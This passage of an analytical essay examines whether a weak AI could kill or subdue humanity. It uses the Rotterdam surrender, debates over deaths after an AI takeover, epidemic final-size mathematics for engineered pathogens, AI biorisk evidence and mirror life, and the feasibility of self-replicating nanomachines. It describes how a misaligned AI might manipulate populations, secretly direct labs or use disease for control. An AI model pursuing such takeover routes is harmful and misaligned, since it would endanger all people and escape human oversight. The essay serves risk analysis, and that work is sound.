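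Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The Observatory says the bombing killed 1,150 people, after which all nine million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered. The dead were about 0.013% of the population, or one person in 7,800. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people, a tenth of Sotala's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

The Dutch surrendered despite the low death toll because a far stronger army had already invaded, and because German bombers could do to other cities what they had just done to Rotterdam. They would not have surrendered to a gang that killed 1,150 people with a bomb and had nothing else. Rotterdam therefore shows that few deaths can be enough to make people surrender, but it is no evidence that a weak attacker could force them to. If anything, it fits the view that a conqueror needs visible superiority.

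The percentage is also misleading because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing. It also obscures the fact that the army had a commander who could surrender for it, so nine million people didn't each have to decide to stop resisting. Nobody can surrender for the whole world, so an AI would have to intimidate many governments, some of them nuclear-armed, or get control of them in some other way.

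German rule also ended within five years, when Allied armies drove the Germans out, so the Dutch surrender doesn't match the permanent loss of control that the Observatory has in mind. An AI that conquered the whole world, though, would face no outside armies.

The occupation does support the Observatory's claim that killing becomes easier once a conqueror is in charge. The Germans murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, roughly three-quarters of the country's Jewish population and nearly 90 times the number of people who died in the bombing. They could register people, order them to report and send them away by train, none of which an army can do to an enemy that is still fighting. But even with this control, they did not kill everyone they targeted. Thousands of Jews survived in hiding, often because neighbours took great risks for them.

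An AI might also gain control without anything like Rotterdam. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate news and social media until people no longer wanted to resist. Moon, the mathematician on the extinction report, has since worked with Benjamin Boudreaux on how people could gradually lose the ability to make their own choices. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says the change might feel like a convenience, or even a relief, until AI had shaped all the options people chose between. He warns that there might be no clear moment when it happened. A population in that position could be much easier to kill than the alert and scattered one the RAND team imagined in 2025.

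An AI in control would still need a reason to kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a large fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs took over, but that extinction seems unlikely. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative. Levin replies in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that there would probably be either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back as the AIs' industry spread over the planet. If he is right, AIs that were killing people as a side effect would soon be at war with them, which would give the AIs a reason to kill everyone.

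The disagreement makes a large difference to the odds of extinction. Greenblatt gives 10% and 90% as examples of how likely someone might think extinction is after a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is one in ten, the risk of extinction by this route would be 1% or 9%. He doesn't think the difference should change what people do now, since a takeover would be a disaster either way. But it matters a great deal for the RAND team's question, because even the 1% risk could easily exceed the chance that an AI would manage to kill everyone without taking control first.

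## Could an engineered pathogen stand in for military strength?

An AI that wanted to kill people without ruling them first would need a weapon that didn't depend on an army. Disease is the leading candidate. Unlike a bomb, a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease) can keep spreading after its release, because each infected person can pass it on. If each case led to three more, one case would lead to 3 new cases, then 9, then 27, and about 3.5 billion in the twentieth round, if there were always new people to infect.

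Disease has sometimes killed far more people than the armies it travelled with, as smallpox did in the Spanish conquests. But successful attacks with disease are extremely rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, partly because the few people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the expertise. A state with the expertise must worry about infecting its own population. An AI can't catch a disease, so it would only have to worry about losing the people who keep it running, and only if it cared about its own survival.

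### How far a disease spreads

The basic reproduction number, *R*, is the number of people one infected person would directly infect, on average, if everyone could still catch the disease. *Final size and convergence rate for an epidemic in heterogeneous population* (2020) explains that a disease can cause an epidemic if *R* is above 1 and enough people can catch it, but not if *R* is below 1.

Even a very infectious disease usually misses some people. Let *z* be the share of the population that catches it by the end. Each of those people exposes *R* others on average, so the average person is exposed *Rz* times. If exposures happen at random, the chance of avoiding all of them is exp(−*Rz*). That must equal the share who escape, which is 1 − *z*. So

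*z* = 1 − exp(−*Rz*).

This is called the final-size equation. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) notes that its result depends only on *R*. If *R* is 3, about 94% of people catch the disease and 6% do not.

| *R* | Share who catch the disease | Share who escape | People who escape, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 42% | 3.4 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 1.7 billion |
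| 3 | 94% | 6% | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 57 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 370,000 |

These people escape even though nobody changes their behaviour. Late in the epidemic, most people a sick person meets have already had the disease, so each case leads to less than one new case and the outbreak fades. Many who do catch it may also survive. If *R* is 3 and the disease kills half of those who catch it, more than four billion people are left.

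The equation is less comforting for a disease that kills nearly everyone who catches it. People who recover are often immune and shield the people around them, but few would recover from such a disease. If it was still around, it could start spreading again if the survivors moved closer together and met as many people as before.

### Why more people would escape in practice

People who knew a deadly disease was coming would try to avoid each other. Suppose *R* is 3 and a fifth of the population isolates itself completely before the disease arrives. Infected people in the other four-fifths then have fewer people to infect, so *R* falls to 2.4 and about 12% of that group also escapes infection. Altogether, 30% of the population escapes, compared with 6% if no one isolates. If half the population isolates, 71% escapes. If more than two-thirds does, *R* falls below 1 and there is no large epidemic.

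Complete isolation is hard to keep up because most people need food deliveries and somebody has to run the water supply. It also works only if people learn about the disease in time. The subsistence farmers whom Rodriguez counts on to rebuild after a collapse would probably find isolation easier than people in cities would.

The equation also treats everyone as equally easy to infect and equally likely to meet everyone else. *Modeling complex systems* (2021) shows that differences between people can greatly affect an epidemic's course and final size. According to *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026), for a given average susceptibility, an epidemic infects the most people when everyone is equally susceptible. For example, suppose half the population catches a disease half as easily as average, and the other half one and a half times as easily.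 With *R* still at 3, about 15% escape infection, compared with 6% if everyone were equally susceptible.

Distance has a similar effect. People mostly meet the same relatives, neighbours and colleagues, so a disease runs out of new people to infect in one place and has to spread to another. It might never reach some remote communities. If 10,000 communities cut themselves off and the disease had a 99% chance of reaching each one, about 100 would remain free of it. The RAND team doubted that a pathogen could kill everyone mainly because of isolated communities like these.

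### Rabbits, frogs and snails

Australia's rabbits show what a very lethal disease does to a large, widespread population. In 1950, Australians introduced the myxomatosis virus to control the wild European rabbits ruining crops. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits and spread across their entire Australian range within five years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that rabbit numbers fell by more than 90%.

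The rabbits survived, partly because the virus became milder. Within two years, slightly less deadly strains were dominant, even though people were still releasing the deadlier kind. These strains killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave the rabbits more time to spread them. Most of the milder strains still killed 70% to 95%, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*. Two years after the virus arrived, the virologist Frank Fenner showed that the rabbits were also evolving resistance.

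People couldn't evolve resistance nearly as fast as rabbits, because a human generation lasts decades. But unlike rabbits, people can work out what is killing them, avoid each other and develop a vaccine. And if a disease killed 99.8% of people alive today, 16 million would remain. That is 20 times the number of survivors in Rodriguez's worst case, where she still thought extinction fairly unlikely.

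Disease has wiped out other species, though. The first definitive case, published in 1996, was a Polynesian tree snail whose last population died of a parasitic infection, according to *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife*. *The Multifaceted Importance of Amphibians* attributes extinctions among frogs and other amphibians to a skin fungus, even in protected, undisturbed habitats. Some amphibians carry the fungus and tolerate it, according to *Amphibian chytridiomycosis*, so it can persist when a more vulnerable species becomes rare.

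It is less clear how many amphibian species the fungus has wiped out. Perhaps 120 have gone extinct in recent decades, according to *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, but habitat loss, pollution and other pressures make it hard to tell how many died out because of disease. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* found confirmed disease in only 15% of the 421 species that the fungus supposedly threatened.

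A disease can wipe out a species, but the snail was already down to its last population, while people live in large numbers on every continent except Antarctica. A first attack on humanity would probably go more like the rabbits' case, though a second disease that struck a few thousand survivors could end as it did for the snail.

### How much can AI help today?

An AI could use disease as a weapon only if it, or people helping it, had the necessary skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled difficult virology work. They randomly chose who could use the best AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and who could use the internet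 but not AI.

The AI didn't make a clear difference. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. These results are evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but they don't rule out a modest one.

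AI models had looked much more impressive in written tests. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models, they found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. So a lack of laboratory practice, which a chatbot can't provide, may not fully explain the gap. That makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because newer models may make fewer mistakes.

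No similar trial of 2026 models seems to exist, but there is other, newer evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners using only the internet. The tasks took place on a computer and required no skill with laboratory equipment. An AI might not always need a person for the physical work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, reducing the cost of making a protein by 40%. The experiments had an ordinary scientific purpose, and people had built and supplied the laboratory.

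### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic distinguishes between helping people make existing biological or chemical weapons and helping them develop new ones. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) treats the model as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. It concludes, "with some uncertainty," that the model could not yet replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. The model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment, and it made mistakes that only an expert would be likely to catch. Anthropic had reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July.

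Humanity has already survived the diseases it knows, so a known pathogen could kill a great many people but is less likely to kill everyone. A new one might be worse. But to replace a few leading specialists, an AI would only have to match them in their own field. It could be ordinary at everything else, so this expertise is a clear example of what Sotala calls a crucial capability.

Anthropic is judging its own product, and it has an interest in the answer. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the judgment about new weapons, raises the concern that this judgment depends on tests that take a lot of human labour. These tests are slow to repeat, while new models appear every few months.

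These tests also measure how much an AI helps a person who is trying to make a weapon. A misaligned AI acting for itself would have to find its own laboratory and either control robots or get people to work for it, perhaps without their knowing why. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. People may be closer to misusing AI for such a project. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Unlike the beginners in the laboratory trial, trained scientists may be able to spot an AI's mistakes.

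### Mirror life

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

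Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists worried that a mirror bacterium could get past many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could live in the wild, it might spread and cause lethal infections in many species.

If they are right, the final-size equation would be a poor guide to the danger, because people wouldn't have to catch the infection from each other. Staying away from other people would offer much less protection than it does in an ordinary epidemic. Mirror life could also destroy crops and wild plants that the survivors needed.

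Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The scientists thought it was probably at least a decade away and would take a large research effort, and they recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror life themselves. AI could shorten the wait by speeding up biology in general. To create mirror life, an AI would need a considerable scientific lead or would have to use work people had already done, but it wouldn't need a stronger army than humanity's.

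### Defences

As Sotala points out, the skill an attacker needs depends on how well people defend themselves. One defence is to control who can buy made-to-order DNA, which has many harmless uses in research. Many sellers check both the customer and the order, but Gammack calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He works for one of these companies and wants the law to require every provider to do the checks. His company already pays for them, so it would benefit if its competitors had to pay too, but that doesn't make him wrong that the checks are largely voluntary.

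The United States has been trying to close it. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 to make the checks compulsory. A federal screening standard was also due to change on October 13, so that companies would check what a piece of DNA does as well as whether it resembles something on a list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not published the promised guidance, according to Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026). A later Homeland Security Newswire round-up lists a *Science* report that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from experts.

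If an attack got past these checks, noticing it early would help a great deal. If cases tripled every five days, doctors who recognized the outbreak ten days sooner would have only a ninth as many cases to deal with. At that rate, growth from a thousand cases to a billion would take about nine weeks. That leaves some time to respond, but much less than it takes to develop an ordinary vaccine.

Protective equipment and clean indoor air could slow a disease that spreads through the air, even before anyone had identified it. A good mask filters out particles whatever they contain, and ventilation and air filters reduce how much of other people's breath everyone inhales. Neither measure would have to work perfectly. If masks halved the spread of a disease and cleaner air halved it again, an *R* of 3 would fall to 0.75 and the outbreak would shrink. An attacker also couldn't stop a mask from working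 through hacking or persuasion. But people would need enough masks, and buildings would need filters, before the outbreak began. Neither measure would protect people much from a disease that spread in some other way.

According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to use AI to develop weapons, and recommends several layers of safeguards. If three independent layers each stopped 90% of attempts, one in a thousand would get through. But an AI that can get past one layer might also be good at getting past the others, so the share that gets through could be much higher.

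AI could strengthen the defences too. A robotic laboratory that can run thousands of experiments could be as useful for developing a treatment as for developing a disease. The Hindustan Times also reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

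### Death, control and extinction

A pathogen reduces the need for military strength most when the outcome is mass death. A disease that infected 94% of people would pass Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths if it killed one in 770 of them. By most estimates, COVID-19 killed more than ten million people, though no army or intelligence directed its spread.

Civilization might survive a much deadlier disease. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century without destroying its kingdoms. But a modern country, unlike those kingdoms, depends on power grids and on food from other continents. It could be in serious trouble if a smaller share of its people died and the rest were too frightened to go to work.

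A pathogen is much less useful for gaining lasting control, because it can't give orders or guard a data centre. It would also kill people the AI needed. If 40 million people kept the world's AIs running, a disease that infected 94% of them and killed half of those infected would leave only about 21 million alive. Many of the survivors might stay at home.

An AI that already had its own robots and power supply could gain far more. Suppose a disease killed 94% of humanity and left the AI's forces unharmed. This would help the AI as much as making its forces 17 times as effective in a war that followed Lanchester's linear law, or nearly 280 times as effective in one that followed his square law. In that sense, a pathogen could replace much of the military strength that an AI would otherwise need. The AI would still have to fight the survivors or persuade them to obey, and both laws are only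 rough guides to real wars.

Extinction takes more than a very deadly disease. If *R* were 3, nearly 500 million people would never catch the disease, even if nobody isolated. To kill them all, the AI would need machines or other weapons that could reach them, or something like mirror life, which nobody yet knows how to make. An AI with only modest power might therefore be able to begin an extinction attempt with a pathogen, but it would need much more power to finish.

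## Could nanotechnology give a weak AI a decisive weapon?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building things with tiny machines that move molecules into exact positions. Nobody has built such machines. If they could copy themselves, as bacteria do, and follow instructions, an AI might be able to use them to reach the people that a disease would miss.

The American engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His central device is the assembler, which would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Drexler expects such machines to be extremely productive because a moving part a million times smaller has a millionth as far to go, so it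 can repeat its movement a million times as often.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets people to make some simple molecular machines without knowing what they are for. Those machines build better ones, which multiply, spread around the world and kill everybody at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do at least this much, and would do something better if it found a way. The scenario doesn't establish the minimum intelligence an AI would need to destroy humanity, because he assumes a mind with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and doesn't specify how high they must be.

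In this scenario, the AI begins with no army and hardly any money. By the time it attacks, it is far stronger than every army on Earth and no longer needs human workers. It gains this military superiority by preparing the attack, so it can't have needed it beforehand. Someone who thinks superiority is necessary could reply that the AI was superior all along, because it knew how to build something nobody else could. Whether that reply works depends on how hard the machines are to invent.

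### Ninety doublings

A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. Suppose a machine of that weight builds a copy of itself, both machines do the same, and so on until they weigh a billion tonnes altogether. Their weight must grow from 10⁻¹² grams to 10¹⁵ grams, which is a factor of 10²⁷. Each doubling multiplies it by two, so the number of doublings is

log₂(10²⁷) ≈ 90.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the machines copy themselves. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimates that the simplest machine able to live off plants and animals would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Drexler's figure for a more general molecular factory is 1,000 seconds.

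| What is doubling | Time to double | Time for 90 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's simplest machine | 100 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| Drexler's molecular factory | 1,000 seconds | 25 hours |
| Fast-growing bacteria | 20 minutes | 30 hours |
| Binder's fully automated economy | 1 year | 90 years |

After 60 of the 90 doublings, the machines would together weigh only about a tonne. Nearly all the growth would come at the end, leaving people little time to react.

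Wealth would hardly matter in such a race compared with an early start. An AI that could afford to start with a kilogram of machines would skip the first 50 doublings, but at 1,000 seconds each, that would save only 14 hours. If two rivals had the same machines and one started a day before the other, it would be 86 doublings ahead and would have about 10²⁶ times as many machines until it ran out of some resource. In an economy that doubles every year, a day's head start gives a lead of only 0.2%.

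The row for bacteria is a reason to doubt this arithmetic. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes and have had billions of years to do it, yet they have never covered the planet in two days. They run out of food, or other organisms eat them.

### Materials, energy and heat

Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." People now call this the grey goo problem. Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated that if most obstacles are ignored, machines copying themselves every 100 seconds could in theory convert all life on Earth into more machines in about three hours. He then worked out what would slow them down.

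One problem is that living things contain the wrong mixture of elements. They have plenty of carbon, but some designs Freitas examined are up to 8% sulphur, while the human body is only 0.2%. A machine that had to collect enough sulphur from its surroundings could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* similarly notes that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A cleverer designer could avoid some scarce elements, so this limit is probably the easiest to get around.

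The energy requirement is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines takes about 100 million joules, nearly all of which ends up as heat. A billion tonnes of machines would then take 10²⁰ joules. That is about three months of humanity's energy use at the 1998 rate given in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999), but machines that double every 1,000 seconds would use half of it in the last 17 minutes. During that time, they would give off heat about 4,000 times as fast as all of human civilization did in 1998, and more than a quarter as fast as the Earth receives energy from the sun.

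Machines that converted all living matter would produce far more heat than this. Freitas considers machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds but must not warm the Earth's surface above an average of 27°C. They reach that limit when they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. Staying within it means the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months instead of half an hour. If the machines were to add only about 4°C to global temperatures, which Freitas thought was close to what climate scientists would immediately notice, the whole process would take about 20 months. He concludes that fast machines would give themselves away by their heat, and that slow ones would leave people time to respond.

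The calculation depends on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler has suggested that a thousandth of that might be enough in theory, which would make the heat limit a thousand times weaker, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

A more serious objection is that an attacker doesn't have to convert everything. McCluskey (2000) argues in *New paper on Grey Goo problem* that machines could do damage equivalent, from a human point of view, to total destruction long before they had produced all that heat. Less conversion means less heat, so Freitas's limit protects the planet's plants and animals as a whole better than it protects people. McCluskey also doubts that detection is the hard part, since people often notice wildfires and invasions early and still can't stop them. Freitas expects defenders to respond with molecular machines as sophisticated as the attacker's. If only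 the AI had such machines, an early warning would help defenders much less.

Drexler later moved away from free-roaming machines. In his letters of 2003, he describes a desktop "nanofactory" with conveyor belts and computers inside, and no swarms of replicating robots. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, such a factory would need electricity, cooling and simple chemicals such as propane. An AI would have to obtain all of these. On Freitas's energy figure, a large power station producing a billion watts could supply enough energy to make 10 kilograms of products a second. With that much power, the factory could no longer double every 1,000 seconds once it weighed 10 tonnes, and making a billion tonnes would take more than 3,000 years. To make the factory grow faster, the AI would have to build more power stations, which would be hard to keep secret.

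### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Experts have argued for decades about whether assemblers are possible. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

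In the exchange of letters that Baum introduced in 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours during the reaction. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, also work without fingers.

Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, or a crystal of silicon, or steel. He argued that wet machines would have most of the limits of living things, while dry ones would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler said that nanofactories would contain no enzymes and would rely on precise positioning instead. In his last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that molecules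 will react if a robot arm pushes them together, but usually not in the way the designer wants, and that the list of reactions that work reliably is probably very short.

Neither Smalley nor Drexler had an experiment that could settle their dispute, and both had concerns beyond the chemistry. Smalley thought frightening stories about nanotechnology would reduce public support for it, and Drexler thought a country that failed to develop it would be disarming itself.

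Smalley seems to have gone too far in claiming that controlled chemistry requires water. Drexler said in 2004 that he couldn't find any scientist who would endorse this claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. Drexler co-founded the institute, but experiments support him on this point. In 2003, a team moved chosen silicon atoms on a dry surface using only mechanical force. Smalley's doubt about the number of reliable reactions is harder to dismiss. If copying a machine took 70 million steps and one step in a million went wrong, each copy would have about 70 faults. For half the copies to be perfect, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Drexler expects spare parts and careful design to deal with some faults, as they do in ordinary factories, but a machine that has to copy itself can't carry unlimited spares.

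The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy (2014) that molecular manufacturing appears compatible in principle with the known laws of physics, but Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus about whether it was feasible, or when, if ever, anyone might develop it.

### Ten months with diamond

Yudkowsky calls his version of these machines "diamondoid bacteria", a term that sounds like biology but that he seems to have made up. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines the real research behind the idea. titotal is a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations.

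In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build an assembler out of diamond-like materials. They hoped to have machines assembling complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the project's listed publications were theoretical.

One of them simulates a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, attaches them and pulls away. The atoms attach easily, but they tend to stay on the tool when it pulls away, because that takes less energy than staying on the surface. In the simulation, the better of two versions of the tool failed four times out of five. A later paper by the project used a more advanced simulation, in which the tool succeeded every time. titotal finds this result surprising, though a commenter suggests a physical reason why it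 could be right.

Only an experiment could show which simulation was correct, and the project had a single experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team abandoned its work on diamond after ten months. The researchers couldn't have told whether a tool had left any atoms behind, because diamond surfaces are so hard to image at atomic scale that apparently only one group had ever done it. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

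In 2023, titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever arrived. Commenters pointed out that two or three private companies were still working on it. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) also describe the field as at an early stage and say its literature relies too heavily on old speculation. Ben Snodin, a researcher quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4% or 5%, and stressed that his guess was unstable.

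Other kinds of molecular machine have done better. Chemists have built "nanocars" with wheels that roll across a surface at up to 300 billionths of a metre an hour. At that speed, one would take about eight years to cross a finger. Researchers have folded DNA into tiny containers and used a DNA robot against tumours in mice. AI has helped most with proteins. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new ones by computer, and the robotic laboratory that GPT-5 directed also made proteins. Because proteins normally work in water, this progress does little to answer Smalley's doubts about dry machines, but it does make engineered organisms seem the nearer danger.

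### Could thinking replace experiments?

People who expect an AI to build nanotechnology quickly usually think it could work out most of the design by reasoning alone. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He thinks a much smarter mind could also learn far more than humans do from the same evidence.

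Yudkowsky acknowledges a mathematical limit on how much each experiment can reveal, but the limit is generous. The answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out at most half of the possibilities, if they are equally likely. Suppose one design in a billion works. Trying them one at a time would take about 500 million attempts on average. A perfect experimenter, who could always devise a test that ruled out half of the remaining designs, would need only 30 tests, or about seven months at one test a week.

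Real tests are less informative, even to a perfect mind. If each test gave the right answer only 60% of the time, it would provide about 0.03 bits of information instead of one. Finding the right design would then take more than 1,000 tests, or about 20 years at one a week. If the experimenter couldn't see the result at all, as Moriarty's team feared with diamond, no number of tests would be enough. An AI could run many tests at once, but it would need a bigger laboratory.

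The AI could try to simulate the tests instead. In titotal's example, AlphaZero learned this way because the rules of Go are simple and a computer can play 100,000 games a minute. We know the rules for atoms too, but computers can't apply them exactly to anything large. Describing *n* interacting particles that each have two possible states takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer and are sometimes wrong, as when the two simulations of the carbon tool gave opposite answers.

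Yudkowsky often points out that critics once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. In 2020, the AI program AlphaFold 2 did this well without being a superintelligence or solving the underlying physics exactly. This is a good reason not to trust claims that a problem is too hard to compute. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable collection of successful reactions on diamond, because hardly anyone has carried one out.

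An AI could greatly speed up the research, but it would still need experiments. If the 60 years in titotal's guess were 80% thinking and 20% laboratory work, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 12 years. To finish in one year, it would also have to do the laboratory work 12 times as fast. titotal doubts this would be easy, since somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why earlier experiments failed. Robots could do much of that work, as GPT-5's 36,000 experiments suggest, but the AI would first have to get the robots without using nanotechnology to build them.

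A commenter on titotal's essay replies that a patient AI might not mind waiting months for its simulations if nobody noticed. Waiting years would be more dangerous for it, because rival AIs might act first. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project, as long as they looked for it.

### Is the inventor already superior?

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree about what a superintelligence could do, but neither gives much reason to think that a weak AI could invent these machines. *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody could train an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, because each failure would cost too much, so the AI would have to succeed at a task very different from any it had practised. An AI of ordinary ability would presumably have to work the way Moriarty's team did.

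A large population of human-level AIs might develop advanced nanotechnology together. They could do an enormous amount of theoretical work, though they would still have to wait for laboratory experiments. But if they achieved in a year or two what the world's scientists couldn't achieve in decades, they would already have overwhelming technological superiority as a group. 80,000 Hours notes that automating science like this would be transformative in its own right. Such AIs would probably find easier ways to gain power long before they had a working assembler.

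Nanotechnology supports the superiority claim if "power" means scientific ability, but counts against it if "power" means soldiers, factories or money. The AI could start out poor, but it would have to be far ahead of everyone else in at least one difficult science. Molecular engineering might be a crucial capability in Sotala's sense, since AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person and can't do anything else. The AI would still need to be good enough at planning and deception to run a secret laboratory, or have people willing to run one for it.

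An AI that only had to use the machines could be much weaker than one that had to invent them. If people developed nanofactories for ordinary manufacturing, an AI might take over an existing one or copy its design. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would give people power and lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI itself goes rogue. Yudkowsky similarly expects that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. But by then governments might also have molecular machines for defence, and a weak AI would no longer be the only one with the weapon.

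Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that none of this matters much, because nanotechnology was only an example and a superintelligence would think of something else. In the discussion of titotal's essay, a commenter compares this to insisting that a ship's boilers will explode, learning that they won't, and then saying the ship will hit a sandbar. The danger may still be real, but there is slightly less reason to believe in it once the example fails. The defenders could be right that a mind far beyond ours would find another way, but their argument relies entirely on that superiority, so it doesn't support the claim that a weaker AI could do the same.
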